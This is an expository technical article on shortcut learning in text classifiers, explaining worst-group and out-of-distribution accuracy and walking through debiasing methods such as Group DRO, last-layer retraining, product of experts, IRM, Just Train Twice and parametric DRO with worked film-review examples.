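# Testing debiasing methods for text classifiers: worst-group and out-of-distribution accuracy on synthetic and real benchmarks

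## What average accuracy hides, and the kinds of distribution shift

A text classifier gives each text one label from a fixed set, such as positive or negative for a film review, or toxic or harmless for an online comment. Developers fit the classifier to labelled examples, called the training data, and then test it on other labelled examples, the test data, that they did not use for fitting. Its accuracy is the share of test examples it labels correctly. In the standard set-up, the training and test data are random samples from the same source.

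A classifier can reach high accuracy in this set-up by relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. Many papers call this a "spurious feature". Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, use the word "Spielberg" as an example. Many of Steven Spielberg's films have good reviews, so his name predicts a positive review, although it conveys no opinion. Relying on the name does no visible harm while the test reviews come from the same source as the training reviews, because it predicts the label equally well in both. But if Spielberg makes a bad film, the classifier can mistake its negative reviews for positive ones. Debiasing methods train or correct a classifier so that it relies less on shortcuts, whether or not these concern social groups.

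### How ordinary training picks up a shortcut

Most experiments on debiasing start from a pretrained encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a vector of numbers and has already been trained on a large amount of unlabelled text. The best known is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced at Google. They hid 15% of the word pieces in a collection of books and Wikipedia articles, about 3.3 billion words, and trained the network to predict the hidden pieces from the text on both sides. To adapt BERT to a task, a developer adds one output layer, which converts the vector for a text into a score for each label, and then fine-tunes the model by training all the parameters further on labelled examples.

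Encoders of this type are old for the field, but they are still used to sort text into fixed labels. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) compared them with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two large language models since overtaken by newer ones, on four standard datasets. The fine-tuned encoders were competitive and often better, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost.

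Large language models that classify from a prompt, without fine-tuning, can also rely on shortcuts. *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 16 diseases for which a patient's gender has no diagnostic value. Changing a single gender word while keeping the clinical evidence the same changed the predicted diagnosis in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease. These figures may not hold for much larger models.

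Fine-tuning normally uses empirical risk minimization (ERM), or ordinary training, which means choosing the parameters $\theta$ that minimize the average loss over the $n$ training examples.

$$L(\theta) = \frac{\ell_1(\theta) + \ell_2(\theta) + \dots + \ell_n(\theta)}{n}$$

Here $L(\theta)$ is the average loss, and $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the loss on example $i$, a penalty that grows as the classifier gives the correct label a lower probability. Every example has the same weight, so if a shortcut leads to the right label in 95% of examples, the remaining 5% add little to the sum. No term in the formula treats a prediction based on a director's name differently from one based on a word of praise.

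We can't make that distinction from correlation alone either, since "wonderful" and "Spielberg" both correlate with positive reviews. Wang and Culotta call the link between a word and a label genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to help determine the label. They look for such links by matching sentences with similar wording. A positive sentence in their data begins "it's refreshing to see a movie that", and its closest match, which has "rare" in place of "refreshing", is negative. The closest match for "under the direction of spielberg" has "kevin" in place of "spielberg", and both sentences are positive. People find it fairly easy to judge whether a single word's link is genuine, and two annotators agreed on 96% of words. But this is a judgement about the task, and someone has to make it before anyone can measure how much a classifier relies on a shortcut.

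### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

Once somebody has named a shortcut, it divides the data into groups. Two facts usually define a group: the label of the text, and whether the shortcut is present. With two labels and one shortcut there are four groups. Let $A_g$ be the share of the texts in group $g$ that a classifier labels correctly, and let $q_g$ be the share of all test texts that belong to $g$. Then

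$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_g q_g A_g, \qquad \text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g A_g.$$

Average accuracy depends on each group's share of the test set, but worst-group accuracy does not. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 film reviews, and a marker word that expresses no opinion, such as a studio's name, appears mostly in negative reviews. A marker-only classifier labels a review negative if it contains the word and positive otherwise. A content classifier ignores the word and is 80% accurate in every group.

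| Group | Reviews | Marker-only classifier: correct | Content classifier: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, marker present | 475 | 475 (100%) | 380 (80%) |
| Negative, marker absent | 25 | 0 (0%) | 20 (80%) |
| Positive, marker present | 25 | 0 (0%) | 20 (80%) |
| Positive, marker absent | 475 | 475 (100%) | 380 (80%) |
| Average accuracy | 1,000 | 95% | 80% |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 0% | 80% |

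The marker-only classifier is 15 points better than the content classifier on average accuracy but 80 points worse on worst-group accuracy. Which measure to use depends on the reviews the classifier will be used on later. If the marker misleads in a share $m$ of those reviews, the marker-only classifier has an accuracy of $1-m$, while the content classifier stays at 80%. The marker-only classifier is therefore more accurate when $m$ is below 20%, as in the test set, where $m = 5\%$.

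Worst-group accuracy has become the usual measure for evaluating debiasing methods. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, call it the field's gold standard, but after training more than 10,000 models they also found that it trades off against other measures, including worst-class precision. It can also hide a low average. A classifier that is right 60% of the time in every group has a worst-group accuracy of 60%, which beats the marker-only classifier but would still be useless for most purposes. Researchers therefore tend to report both numbers. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses worst-group accuracy as its primary measure and also reports average accuracy, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports both as well.

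### Three tasks and their shortcuts

Sentiment classifiers can use the names of people and products as shortcuts. When Wang and Culotta fitted a word-counting classifier to film reviews, "seagal", from the actor Steven Seagal, received a larger weight than "failure".

A toxicity classifier has to find comments that are rude or disrespectful, or that might drive others out of a discussion. Because ethnic and religious groups are frequent targets of abuse, the classifier can use the mention of a group as a shortcut and label harmless comments about it as toxic. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Chen and colleagues) gives "I am a black woman" as an example of a harmless comment at risk. It cites an ordinarily trained classifier with an average accuracy of 92.6% that was right on only 69.2% of the non-toxic comments mentioning Black people.

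In natural language inference, a classifier decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) traced a shortcut to how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. Given a premise about a woman who sells bamboo sticks, one worker wrote, as a contradiction, that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks". Adding a negation is a quick way to contradict a sentence, so words like "no", "never" and "nothing" came to signal contradiction. A simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis was right 67% of the time on SNLI, a large inference dataset, and about 53% of the time on its more varied successor MultiNLI, where always choosing the most common label gives about 35%.

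*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Jaimes, 2025) reports similar results for a newer encoder, which reached 89.4% on SNLI with both sentences and 61.6% with the hypothesis alone. Such a result proves that the shortcut is available, but not that a classifier with access to both sentences uses it. Gururangan and colleagues gave stronger evidence of use by splitting the test examples into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models on SNLI scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones, though the hard examples may also be difficult for other reasons.

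*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests directly whether a classifier uses a suspected feature. It edits a text to remove the feature without changing the correct label, then checks whether the classifier's probability for the label associated with that feature falls. On MultiNLI, the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high with "never" as without it. Of ten correlated features examined there, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a later encoder of the same family, on six. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, had an odds ratio of 10 but affected neither encoder. A strong correlation in the data therefore does not prove that a classifier relies on it. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the edits are imperfect, because removing one feature can disturb others.

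The same procedure found no exploited shortcuts in sentiment classification. The candidates were opinion words, which are relevant to the task, so the result does not rule out shortcuts based on names such as Spielberg.

Three sets of results for ordinary training show how much average and worst-group accuracy differ on real data. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) divided MultiNLI into six groups by combining its three labels with the presence or absence of a negation word. For toxicity, the usual dataset is CivilComments, which is grouped by label and the identities a comment mentions.

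| Dataset | Results from | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Sagawa and colleagues | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| MultiNLI | Liu and colleagues | 82.4% | 67.9% |
| CivilComments | Liu and colleagues | 92.6% | 59.4% |
| CivilComments | Ravuru and Srivastava | 92.6% | 59.0% |

The gap is about 15 to 17 points on MultiNLI and 33 to 34 on CivilComments. The two MultiNLI results come from teams that share several members, but the two CivilComments results, which are nearly the same, come from separate teams. The gap does not show up in training accuracy, since the BERT model of Sagawa and colleagues was right on 99.9% of the training examples even in its worst group. The two gaps are not directly comparable because the datasets have different numbers of groups. The CivilComments groups also overlap, since one comment can mention several identities, so the formula above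 would count some comments twice. The average there is instead the share of all comments that the classifier labels correctly.

### Four ways in which test data can differ

Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on test data from a different distribution than the training data. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) groups three lines of research under this term: new domains, biases in datasets, and deliberate attacks on a classifier. Four kinds of shift matter most for judging a debiasing method.

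The mildest is a change in group proportions, or subpopulation shift. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of benchmarks for realistic shifts, write the training and test data as two mixtures of the same parts:

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_g q_g^{\text{train}} P_g, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_g q_g^{\text{test}} P_g.$$

The texts within each group, $P_g$, stay the same, and only the weights $q_g$ change. Such a test measures whether a classifier stays accurate when groups that were rare in training become common. If the marker in the film reviews points to the wrong label half the time instead of 5% of the time, the marker-only classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to 50%, while the content classifier's stays at 80%. Group proportions can be uneven for reasons other than a shortcut. Yang and colleagues do not count MultiNLI as a case of spurious correlation, because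 its main problem is that negation is rare under every label. They classify CivilComments as having both rare identities and few toxic comments.

With a reversed shortcut, the cue that went with one label in training goes with the other at test time, as it might in reviews of a bad Spielberg film. This tests whether the classifier follows the cue even when it usually points to the wrong label. If we swap the sizes of the large and small groups among the 1,000 reviews, the marker-only classifier gets 5% accuracy. In the formula, this is only an extreme change of weights. A reversal is useful in practice because reliance on the shortcut lowers average accuracy, so we can detect it without group labels on the test data. Real reversals seldom change only the weights, because reviews of a new film also contain new names and new complaints.

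A challenge set tests whether a classifier relies on a particular shortcut, using examples where that shortcut gives the wrong answer. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that inference models predict entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. Their challenge set, HANS, contains pairs for which this rule fails. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor." BERT and three older models did well on MultiNLI but mostly scored below 10% on such pairs, where guessing gives 50%.

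*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) classes HANS as covariate shift, where the inputs change but the correct label for any given input stays the same. But challenge sets differ in what they change, and a classifier may do well on one kind and fail on another. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) distinguishes sets that add irrelevant material, such as a negation phrase, from sets that replace the words that determine the label, for instance with antonyms.

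The last kind is a new source, or domain shift, where the test text comes from writers, products or platforms that are absent from the training data. In Koh and colleagues' notation, the test sources have a weight of zero in training. Such a test doesn't require researchers to name a shortcut. A fall in accuracy may come from unfamiliar vocabulary or a different labelling standard as easily as from a misleading cue. The boundary with subpopulation shift is not sharp, since a source may be present in the training data but very rare. Koh and colleagues classify their Amazon dataset, which contains product reviews by 2,586 users, as a hybrid of the two.

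A method that works under one kind of distribution shift may fail under another. Koh and colleagues warn that robustness to artificial shifts may not carry over to natural ones. The cases they cite come from image recognition. Some models withstand corrupted pictures but not a change of dataset, and one method improves performance on a standard collection of photographs but consistently hurts it on satellite images.

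## How the debiasing methods work and what they must be told

Most debiasing methods keep the loss function of ordinary training but give more weight to examples where the shortcut predicts the wrong label, so that following the shortcut no longer lowers the total loss. Finding those examples is the hard part. Some methods need a group label for every training example. Liu and colleagues point out that for toxicity, this means annotating each comment with all the identities it mentions. Other methods need group labels on a smaller set, a description of the shortcut, or training data from several sources, and some need only the ordinary labels.

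Developers can also use group labels after training, to choose between models. Every method has hyperparameters, such as the number of passes through the training data, and developers set them by comparing models on a validation set of labelled examples kept out of training. A method that ignores groups in training may still use group labels for this model selection. A comparison of two methods is therefore fair only if both have the same information in training and in model selection.

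### Group labels for every training example

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), the method of Sagawa and colleagues, minimizes the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss over the training examples in group $g$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta), \qquad q_g \ge 0, \quad \sum_g q_g = 1.$$

Each choice of the weights $q$ describes a possible test distribution in which group $g$ has the share $q_g$. Together these form the uncertainty set, the range of test distributions the classifier should handle. The sum is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss, so the inner maximum equals $\max_g L_g(\theta)$. The classifier never receives the group label as an input, so it can classify new texts whose group is unknown.

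Sagawa and colleagues solve the problem by updating the group weights and the classifier in turn:

1. Draw a training example from a group $g$ and compute its loss $\ell$.
2. Multiply $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta \ell)$, where $\eta$ is a step size, then rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
3. Adjust the parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss on this example, with a step proportional to $q_g$.

A group's weight rises quickly while its loss is high and falls once other groups have higher losses. An earlier algorithm picked the worst group at each step, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable. Their gradual update adds less than 5% to the running time. It can still fail to beat ordinary training when the network fits every training example, because the loss is then close to zero in all groups.

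A classifier tends to do worse on new examples from a group when it has seen few training examples from that group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose a variant that adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a hyperparameter. For groups of 25 and 475 reviews, the added terms are $0.2C$ and about $0.05C$, so the small group counts as the worst one more often.

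Reweighting is a simpler method that multiplies each example's loss by a fixed weight, usually the inverse of its group's share of the training data. The 1,000 film reviews from the previous section show the effect. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Suppose the marker-only classifier gives a probability of 95% to the label that the marker indicates. Its loss is then $-\ln 0.95 = 0.051$ when the marker is right and $-\ln 0.05 = 2.996$ when it is wrong. Suppose the content classifier, which is right 80% of the time in every group, gives a probability of 80% to the label it chooses. Its average loss in every group is then $-0.8 \ln 0.8 - 0.2 \ln 0.2 = 0.500$.

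Weighting each review in a large group by $250/475 = 0.526$ and each review in a small group by $250/25 = 10$ gives each of the four groups a total weight of 250.

| Group | Reviews | Weight per review | Marker-only classifier: loss | Content classifier: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, marker present | 475 | 0.526 | 0.051 | 0.500 |
| Negative, marker absent | 25 | 10 | 2.996 | 0.500 |
| Positive, marker present | 25 | 10 | 2.996 | 0.500 |
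| Positive, marker absent | 475 | 0.526 | 0.051 | 0.500 |
| Ordinary average | 1,000 | 1 | 0.199 | 0.500 |
| Reweighted average | 1,000 | | 1.524 | 0.500 |
| Worst group (Group DRO) | | | 2.996 | 0.500 |

Ordinary training favors the marker-only classifier because its loss is 0.199, compared with 0.500 for the other classifier. Reweighting reverses the order. The marker-only classifier could lower its reweighted loss by becoming less confident, but the marker is right only half the time in the reweighted data. The best it can do is assign each label a probability of 50%, which gives a loss of 0.693, still higher than the other classifier's.

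Group DRO also reverses the order, but its weights depend on each group's loss rather than its size. With the marker-only classifier, equal starting weights and a step size of 1, one update for every group would raise the weight of each small group from 25% to 47.5%. A step size of 0.01 would raise it only to 25.4%. With the content classifier, the weights would stay equal because all four groups have the same loss.

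Subsampling discards examples instead of weighting them. In the SUBG version, the developer randomly cuts every group to the size of the smallest one and then trains as usual. Here that leaves 25 reviews per group, or 100 of the original 1,000. The groups are balanced as they are with reweighting, but the classifier trains on far fewer different texts. Developers can also keep all the data and draw the examples for each training step so that the groups appear equally often.

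Group DRO can find solutions that balancing the groups cannot. Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the parameters, some set of fixed weights leads to the same solution as minimizing the worst-case loss. These weights need not be the inverse of each group's share, because some groups are harder to fit than others. Neural network losses are not convex, so there may be no suitable weights. In a toy example with two data points, they show that minimizing the worst-case loss brings it down to 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights leads to a solution where it is 1.0.

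Group labels can also help shape the vectors inside the network. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* adds a penalty to the worst-group loss, based on the mean vector of each group during training. The difference between the means for negative reviews with and without the marker gives a direction associated with the shortcut. The difference between the means for negative and positive reviews that both contain the marker gives a direction associated with the task. The penalty grows as the last layer's weights align with the shortcut direction and shrinks as they align with the task direction.

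### Group labels on a small held-out set

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) needs group labels on far fewer examples. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) observe that a network trained in the ordinary way often computes features relevant to the task as well as the shortcut. When it does, the problem is that the last layer gives the shortcut too much weight. They first train the whole network in the ordinary way, without group labels. Then they discard the last layer, freeze the rest, and train a new last layer on a small set in which all groups are equally large.

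Let $h(x)$ be the vector that the frozen network computes for text $x$, and let $W$ be the matrix of weights that turns it into a score for each label. The second stage is a logistic regression on the $m$ examples of the balanced set:

$$\min_W \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(W h(x_i), y_i\big) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_1 .$$

The last term is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$. It pushes many weights to exactly zero, which helps because the balanced set is small relative to the number of features. If a validation set had the same proportions as the 1,000 reviews, a balanced subset would contain 100 reviews, while the standard BERT model produces 768 features per text. To use more of the data, Kirichenko and colleagues repeat the regression on 10 random balanced subsets and average the weights. The only hyperparameter they tune in the second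 stage is $\lambda$, which they choose by splitting the validation set in half before refitting on all of it.

Retraining the last layer can work only if the frozen network has kept the information the task requires. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on images that combined an easy shortcut with a harder feature that determined the label. In most cases they could recover the harder feature from the network's vectors, even when the original classifier misclassified every example in its worst group. Recovery failed when the shortcut predicted the training label perfectly and was also much simpler than the real feature.

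Several methods use the small set differently. Spread Spurious Attribute uses it to train a model that predicts group labels, then runs Group DRO on the predicted groups, according to *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022). Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, object that DFR restricts the crucial stage of training to the few examples with group labels. They train the last layer on other examples, which have no group labels, and use the labelled set only to choose the weights of those examples. After each retraining, they estimate how slightly increasing each example's weight would change the loss on each group in the labelled set, then adjust the weights to reduce the worst losses. Because only the last layer changes, they can make this estimate without retracing the training of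 the whole network.

*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) removes the group labels from the second stage. The simplest version retrains the last layer on held-out data balanced by class rather than by group. A second version, selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), finetunes the last layer on held-out examples that the trained classifier gets wrong, or on which it disagrees with a more regularized model, such as a copy from earlier in training. The worst group tends to make up a larger share of these disagreements than of the held-out data as a whole. SELF still uses a small set with group labels for model selection, but the simplest version does not.

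Ordinary training can also balance the labels, by subsampling the common ones or drawing each label equally often. This helps when a label is rare, as the toxic label is in CivilComments, but it would change nothing in the film reviews, whose labels are already balanced.

### A named shortcut

Researchers may know what the shortcut is without having a group label for each example. In natural language inference, for instance, they know that the hypothesis alone gives away many labels. Product of experts (PoE) turns this knowledge into a bias model, a classifier that can use only the shortcut, such as one that sees the hypothesis but not the premise. *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020) trains the bias model first and freezes it. It then trains the main model on the combined prediction

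$$\hat p = \operatorname{softmax}(\log p + \log b), \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \hat p_y = \frac{p_y b_y}{\sum_k p_k b_k}.$$

Here $p_y$ and $b_y$ are the probabilities that the main model and the bias model give to label $y$. The softmax rescales the products so that they sum to 1. Training minimizes $-\log \hat p_y$ for the correct label but updates only the main model. At test time, the developer removes the bias model and uses $p$ alone.

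This discourages the shortcut because the main model learns little from examples that the bias model already classifies correctly with confidence. When the loss is $-\log \hat p_y$, its derivative with respect to the main model's score for the correct label is $-(1 - \hat p_y)$. For these examples, $\hat p_y$ is close to 1, so the gradient, which determines how far each example moves the parameters, is close to 0.

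In the film reviews, a bias model that sees only the marker gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 when the marker is right and 0.05 when it is wrong. A main model that starts at 50% for each label leaves these probabilities unchanged in the product. The gradient then has size 0.05 for each of the 950 reviews where the marker is right and 0.95 for each of the 50 where it is wrong. The total is the same for both groups ($950 \times 0.05 = 50 \times 0.95 = 47.5$), so the main model gains nothing at this point by following the marker. In ordinary training, every gradient would start at size 0.5, and the total for the reviews where the marker is right would be 19 times the total for the rest.

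*An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* also describes a simpler method that multiplies each example's loss by $1 - b_y$. These weights stay fixed, whereas the gradient in PoE also depends on what the main model has learned so far. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) keeps the product but replaces the single bias model with several and combines their outputs through a softmax.

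The name doesn't always refer to the product. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses it for a weighted loss in which example $x_i$ has the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{\text{confidence}(B(x_i))^\lambda + \epsilon},$$

where $B$ is a hypothesis-only model, $\lambda$ controls how strongly confidence matters and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If confidence means the probability of the label that $B$ predicts, the two methods treat some examples in opposite ways. An example on which the bias model is confidently wrong would get a low weight here, but it produces a large gradient in PoE. Results for one method therefore don't carry over to the other.

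PoE also has a drawback that doesn't depend on how well the bias model works. It reduces the influence of examples that are easy for the bias model, even when they contain useful evidence about the task.

### Several training environments

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) needs neither group labels nor a description of the shortcut, but it does need training data that come in several parts, known as environments. An environment might be a source, such as formal book reviews or informal tweets. The assumption is that the words relevant to the task predict the label equally well everywhere, while the strength of the shortcut varies. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, state the objective as

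$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad w \in \arg\min_{\tilde w} R^e(\tilde w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every } e.$$

Here $\Phi$ turns a text into features, $w$ turns the features into a prediction, and $R^e$ is the loss in environment $e$. The constraint requires the same $w$ to be the best choice in every environment. A feature whose link to the label changes between environments would need a different $w$ in each, so the constraint rules it out.

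This problem contains a separate minimization for each environment, which makes it impractical to solve. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), which introduced the method, therefore proposes an approximation called IRMv1. It lets $\Phi$ produce the scores for the labels directly and fixes $w$ at the number 1:

$$\min_\Phi \sum_e \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \big\lVert \nabla_{w|w=1} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\rVert^2 \Big].$$

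The second term measures how much the loss in environment $e$ would change if we multiplied all the scores by a number slightly above or below 1. If $\Phi$ is at its best scale in every environment, this term is zero. The hyperparameter $\lambda$ sets the balance between fitting the data and keeping the penalty small.

To see what the penalty detects, suppose the film reviews now come from two environments of equal size, and the marker matches the correct label in 90% of reviews in one and 70% in the other. It matches in 80% of the pooled reviews, so a marker-only classifier minimizes its average loss by giving a probability of 80% to the label that the marker indicates. That loss is 0.500, the same as the content classifier's, so ordinary training does not favor either classifier.

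IRMv1 gives the two classifiers different penalties. A two-label classifier that gives 80% to its chosen label has a score of $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386$, and if it is right with frequency $a$, the derivative in the penalty is $1.386 \times (0.8 - a)$. For the marker-only classifier, this is $-0.139$ in the first environment, where it should be more confident, and $+0.139$ in the second, where it should be less confident. The squares add up to a penalty of 0.038. The content classifier is right 80% of the time in both environments, so its penalty is zero. If the marker were also right 80% of the time in both, the marker-only classifier's penalty would be zero too, and IRMv1 could not reject it. Data from many sources are therefore not enough unless the shortcut's reliability varies between them.

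Small amounts of data cause two further problems. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) notes that the objective uses the expected loss over all possible texts, but a developer can only measure the loss on a sample. *Malign Overfitting* (2022) cites proofs that the penalty cannot distinguish between solutions that reach zero loss, so it is useless once a network fits its training data perfectly. Grunenwald and colleagues limit what the network can fit by freezing the encoder and training only a linear last layer, which also lets them compare IRMv1 and ordinary training on identical parameters.

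### Learning from a first model's mistakes

When nobody has named the shortcut or divided the data, an ordinarily trained classifier may reveal the relevant examples through its errors. Just Train Twice (JTT), the method of Liu and colleagues, works in two stages. It first trains a classifier in the ordinary way for a limited number of steps, $T$, and collects the training examples that this classifier gets wrong in an error set $E$. Then it trains a new classifier from the start on the weighted loss

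$$\lambda_{\text{up}} \sum_{i \in E} \ell_i(\theta) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell_i(\theta),$$

where $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the loss on example $i$. In practice, this means including each example from $E$ in the training data $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times.

If the first classifier relied only on the marker in the film reviews, $E$ would contain exactly the 50 reviews in which the marker points to the wrong label. Setting $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 19$ would then give each small group the same total weight as a large one, as reweighting with known groups does. Setting $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 1$ gives ordinary training. Real error sets also contain texts that are mislabeled or difficult for other reasons. Stopping early matters because a network trained for too long can fit even the examples in which the marker is wrong, which leaves $E$ empty.

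*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) trains two networks at the same time. In image experiments, the paper found that a shortcut does harm only if it is easier to learn than the task. A network trained to recognize digits relied on their colour when colour and digit were correlated, but one trained to recognize colours didn't rely on the digits. The network also learned the harmful shortcuts first and only later fitted the examples that contradicted them.

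The method therefore trains one network, $f_B$, to be as biased as possible. It uses the generalized cross-entropy loss $(1 - p_y^q)/q$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct label and $q$ is a number between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p_y^q$. With $q = 0.7$, an example with $p_y = 0.95$ keeps 96% of its gradient and one with $p_y = 0.05$ keeps 12%, so training mainly reinforces what the network already gets right. As $q$ approaches 0, the loss becomes cross-entropy.

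The second network, $f_D$, is the one the developer will use. Its loss on each example has the weight

$$\mathcal{W}(x) = \frac{\text{CE}(f_B(x), y)}{\text{CE}(f_B(x), y) + \text{CE}(f_D(x), y)},$$

where CE is the cross-entropy loss. If $f_B$ has become the marker-only classifier while $f_D$ still gives each label 50%, a review where the marker is right has a weight of $0.051/(0.051+0.693) = 0.07$, and one where it misleads has a weight of 0.81. The weights change as both networks train, whereas JTT fixes its error set once. Both methods depend on the shortcut being easy. If the first network learned the task before the shortcut, its errors would point to the wrong examples.

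### Worst cases without known groups

Group DRO protects against shifts between known groups. Other forms of DRO keep its min-max structure but define the uncertainty set without groups. One widely used version minimizes the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which Liu and colleagues write as

$$\max_q \sum_{i=1}^n q_i \, \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta), \qquad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}, \quad \sum_i q_i = 1.$$

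The weights now apply to single examples, and the cap limits each weight. The sum is largest when the examples with the highest losses get the maximum weight, so CVaR is the average loss on the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the data. If $\alpha$ is no larger than the share of the smallest group, this average is at least as high as the loss of any group, known or unknown.

The objective is pessimistic because it protects against every possible group. With $\alpha = 2.5\%$, the smallest group's share of the film reviews, the CVaR of the content classifier is 1.609, which is the loss on 25 of the reviews it gets wrong. Its loss in each actual group is only 0.500. These 25 reviews don't correspond to any group a developer would care about, and the set changes during training because the method recomputes the worst fraction at each step.

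KL DRO sets a softer limit, allowing any reweighting $q$ of the training distribution $p$ whose Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $p$ (the average of $\log(q/p)$ under $q$) stays below a bound. The worst such distribution gives each example a weight proportional to $\exp(\ell/\tau)$, where $\ell$ is the example's loss and the temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply weight concentrates on high losses. For the marker-only classifier and $\tau = 1$, a review where the marker is wrong gets 19 times the weight of one where it is right, as in reweighting with known groups. But a mislabelled review with the same loss would get the same weight, because the formula depends only on the loss.

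P-DRO, short for parametric DRO, replaces these formulas with a second neural network, the adversary. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021), in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use a language model $q_\psi$ that assigns a probability to each text together with its label. They first fit the model to the training data, which gives $q_{\psi_0}$, and then keep training it to assign more probability to examples on which the classifier has a high loss. The classifier minimizes the average of

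$$\frac{q_\psi(x,y)}{q_{\psi_0}(x,y)} \, \ell(x,y;\theta)$$

over real training examples. The ratio shows how much more common the example would be in the adversary's distribution than in the original one. At the start it equals 1, so the first step is the same as in ordinary training. The adversary never has to write any texts itself, which protects the classifier from learning from nonsense if the language model is poor.

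Training the adversary directly to maximize the loss was unstable, so Michel and colleagues instead train it to imitate the training data with each example weighted by $\exp(\ell/\tau)$. Putting the weights on a common scale would require the loss on the entire training set, so they estimate the scale from the last $k$ batches, the small sets of examples that the network processes together. The method adds three hyperparameters to the classifier's own: the temperature $\tau$, $k$ and the adversary's learning rate.

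RP-DRO, or ratio-based P-DRO, dispenses with the language model. In *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios* (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2022), the adversary is an ordinary network that reads each example $i$ and produces a score $f_i$. A softmax over the $n$ examples of a batch turns the scores into weights:

$$\tilde r_i = \frac{\exp(f_i)}{\exp(f_1) + \exp(f_2) + \dots + \exp(f_n)}.$$

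The classifier changes its parameters to reduce $\sum_i \tilde r_i \ell_i$, while the adversary changes its own to increase

$$\sum_i \tilde r_i \ell_i - \tau \sum_i \tilde r_i \log \tilde r_i .$$

The second term discourages very uneven weights. Because the weights in each batch sum to 1, the adversary can't raise the total by making every weight larger. But an example's weight then depends on the other examples in its batch, and a batch of one would reduce the method to ordinary training. The only extra hyperparameter to tune is $\tau$.

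RP-DRO's adversary is a network that computes each example's weight from its text and label. If the adversary could choose every weight freely, the best choice would be proportional to $\exp(\ell_i/\tau)$, and RP-DRO would amount to KL DRO within each batch. The network can easily raise the weight of all positive reviews that contain a marker, but it has more difficulty singling out one mislabelled review. Michel and colleagues suggest that this should make RP-DRO less sensitive to wrong labels. They also update both networks one step at a time, because an adversary trained for many steps between classifier updates could approach the KL solution.

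Q-Diversity tries to recover the groups by training a second classifier, the group assigner, to sort examples into a majority that follows the shortcut and a minority that doesn't (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023, *Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization*). Training alternates between two steps. The first uses the main classifier's loss on each estimated group to improve the assigner's division. The second trains the main classifier on the estimated groups with the Group DRO update.

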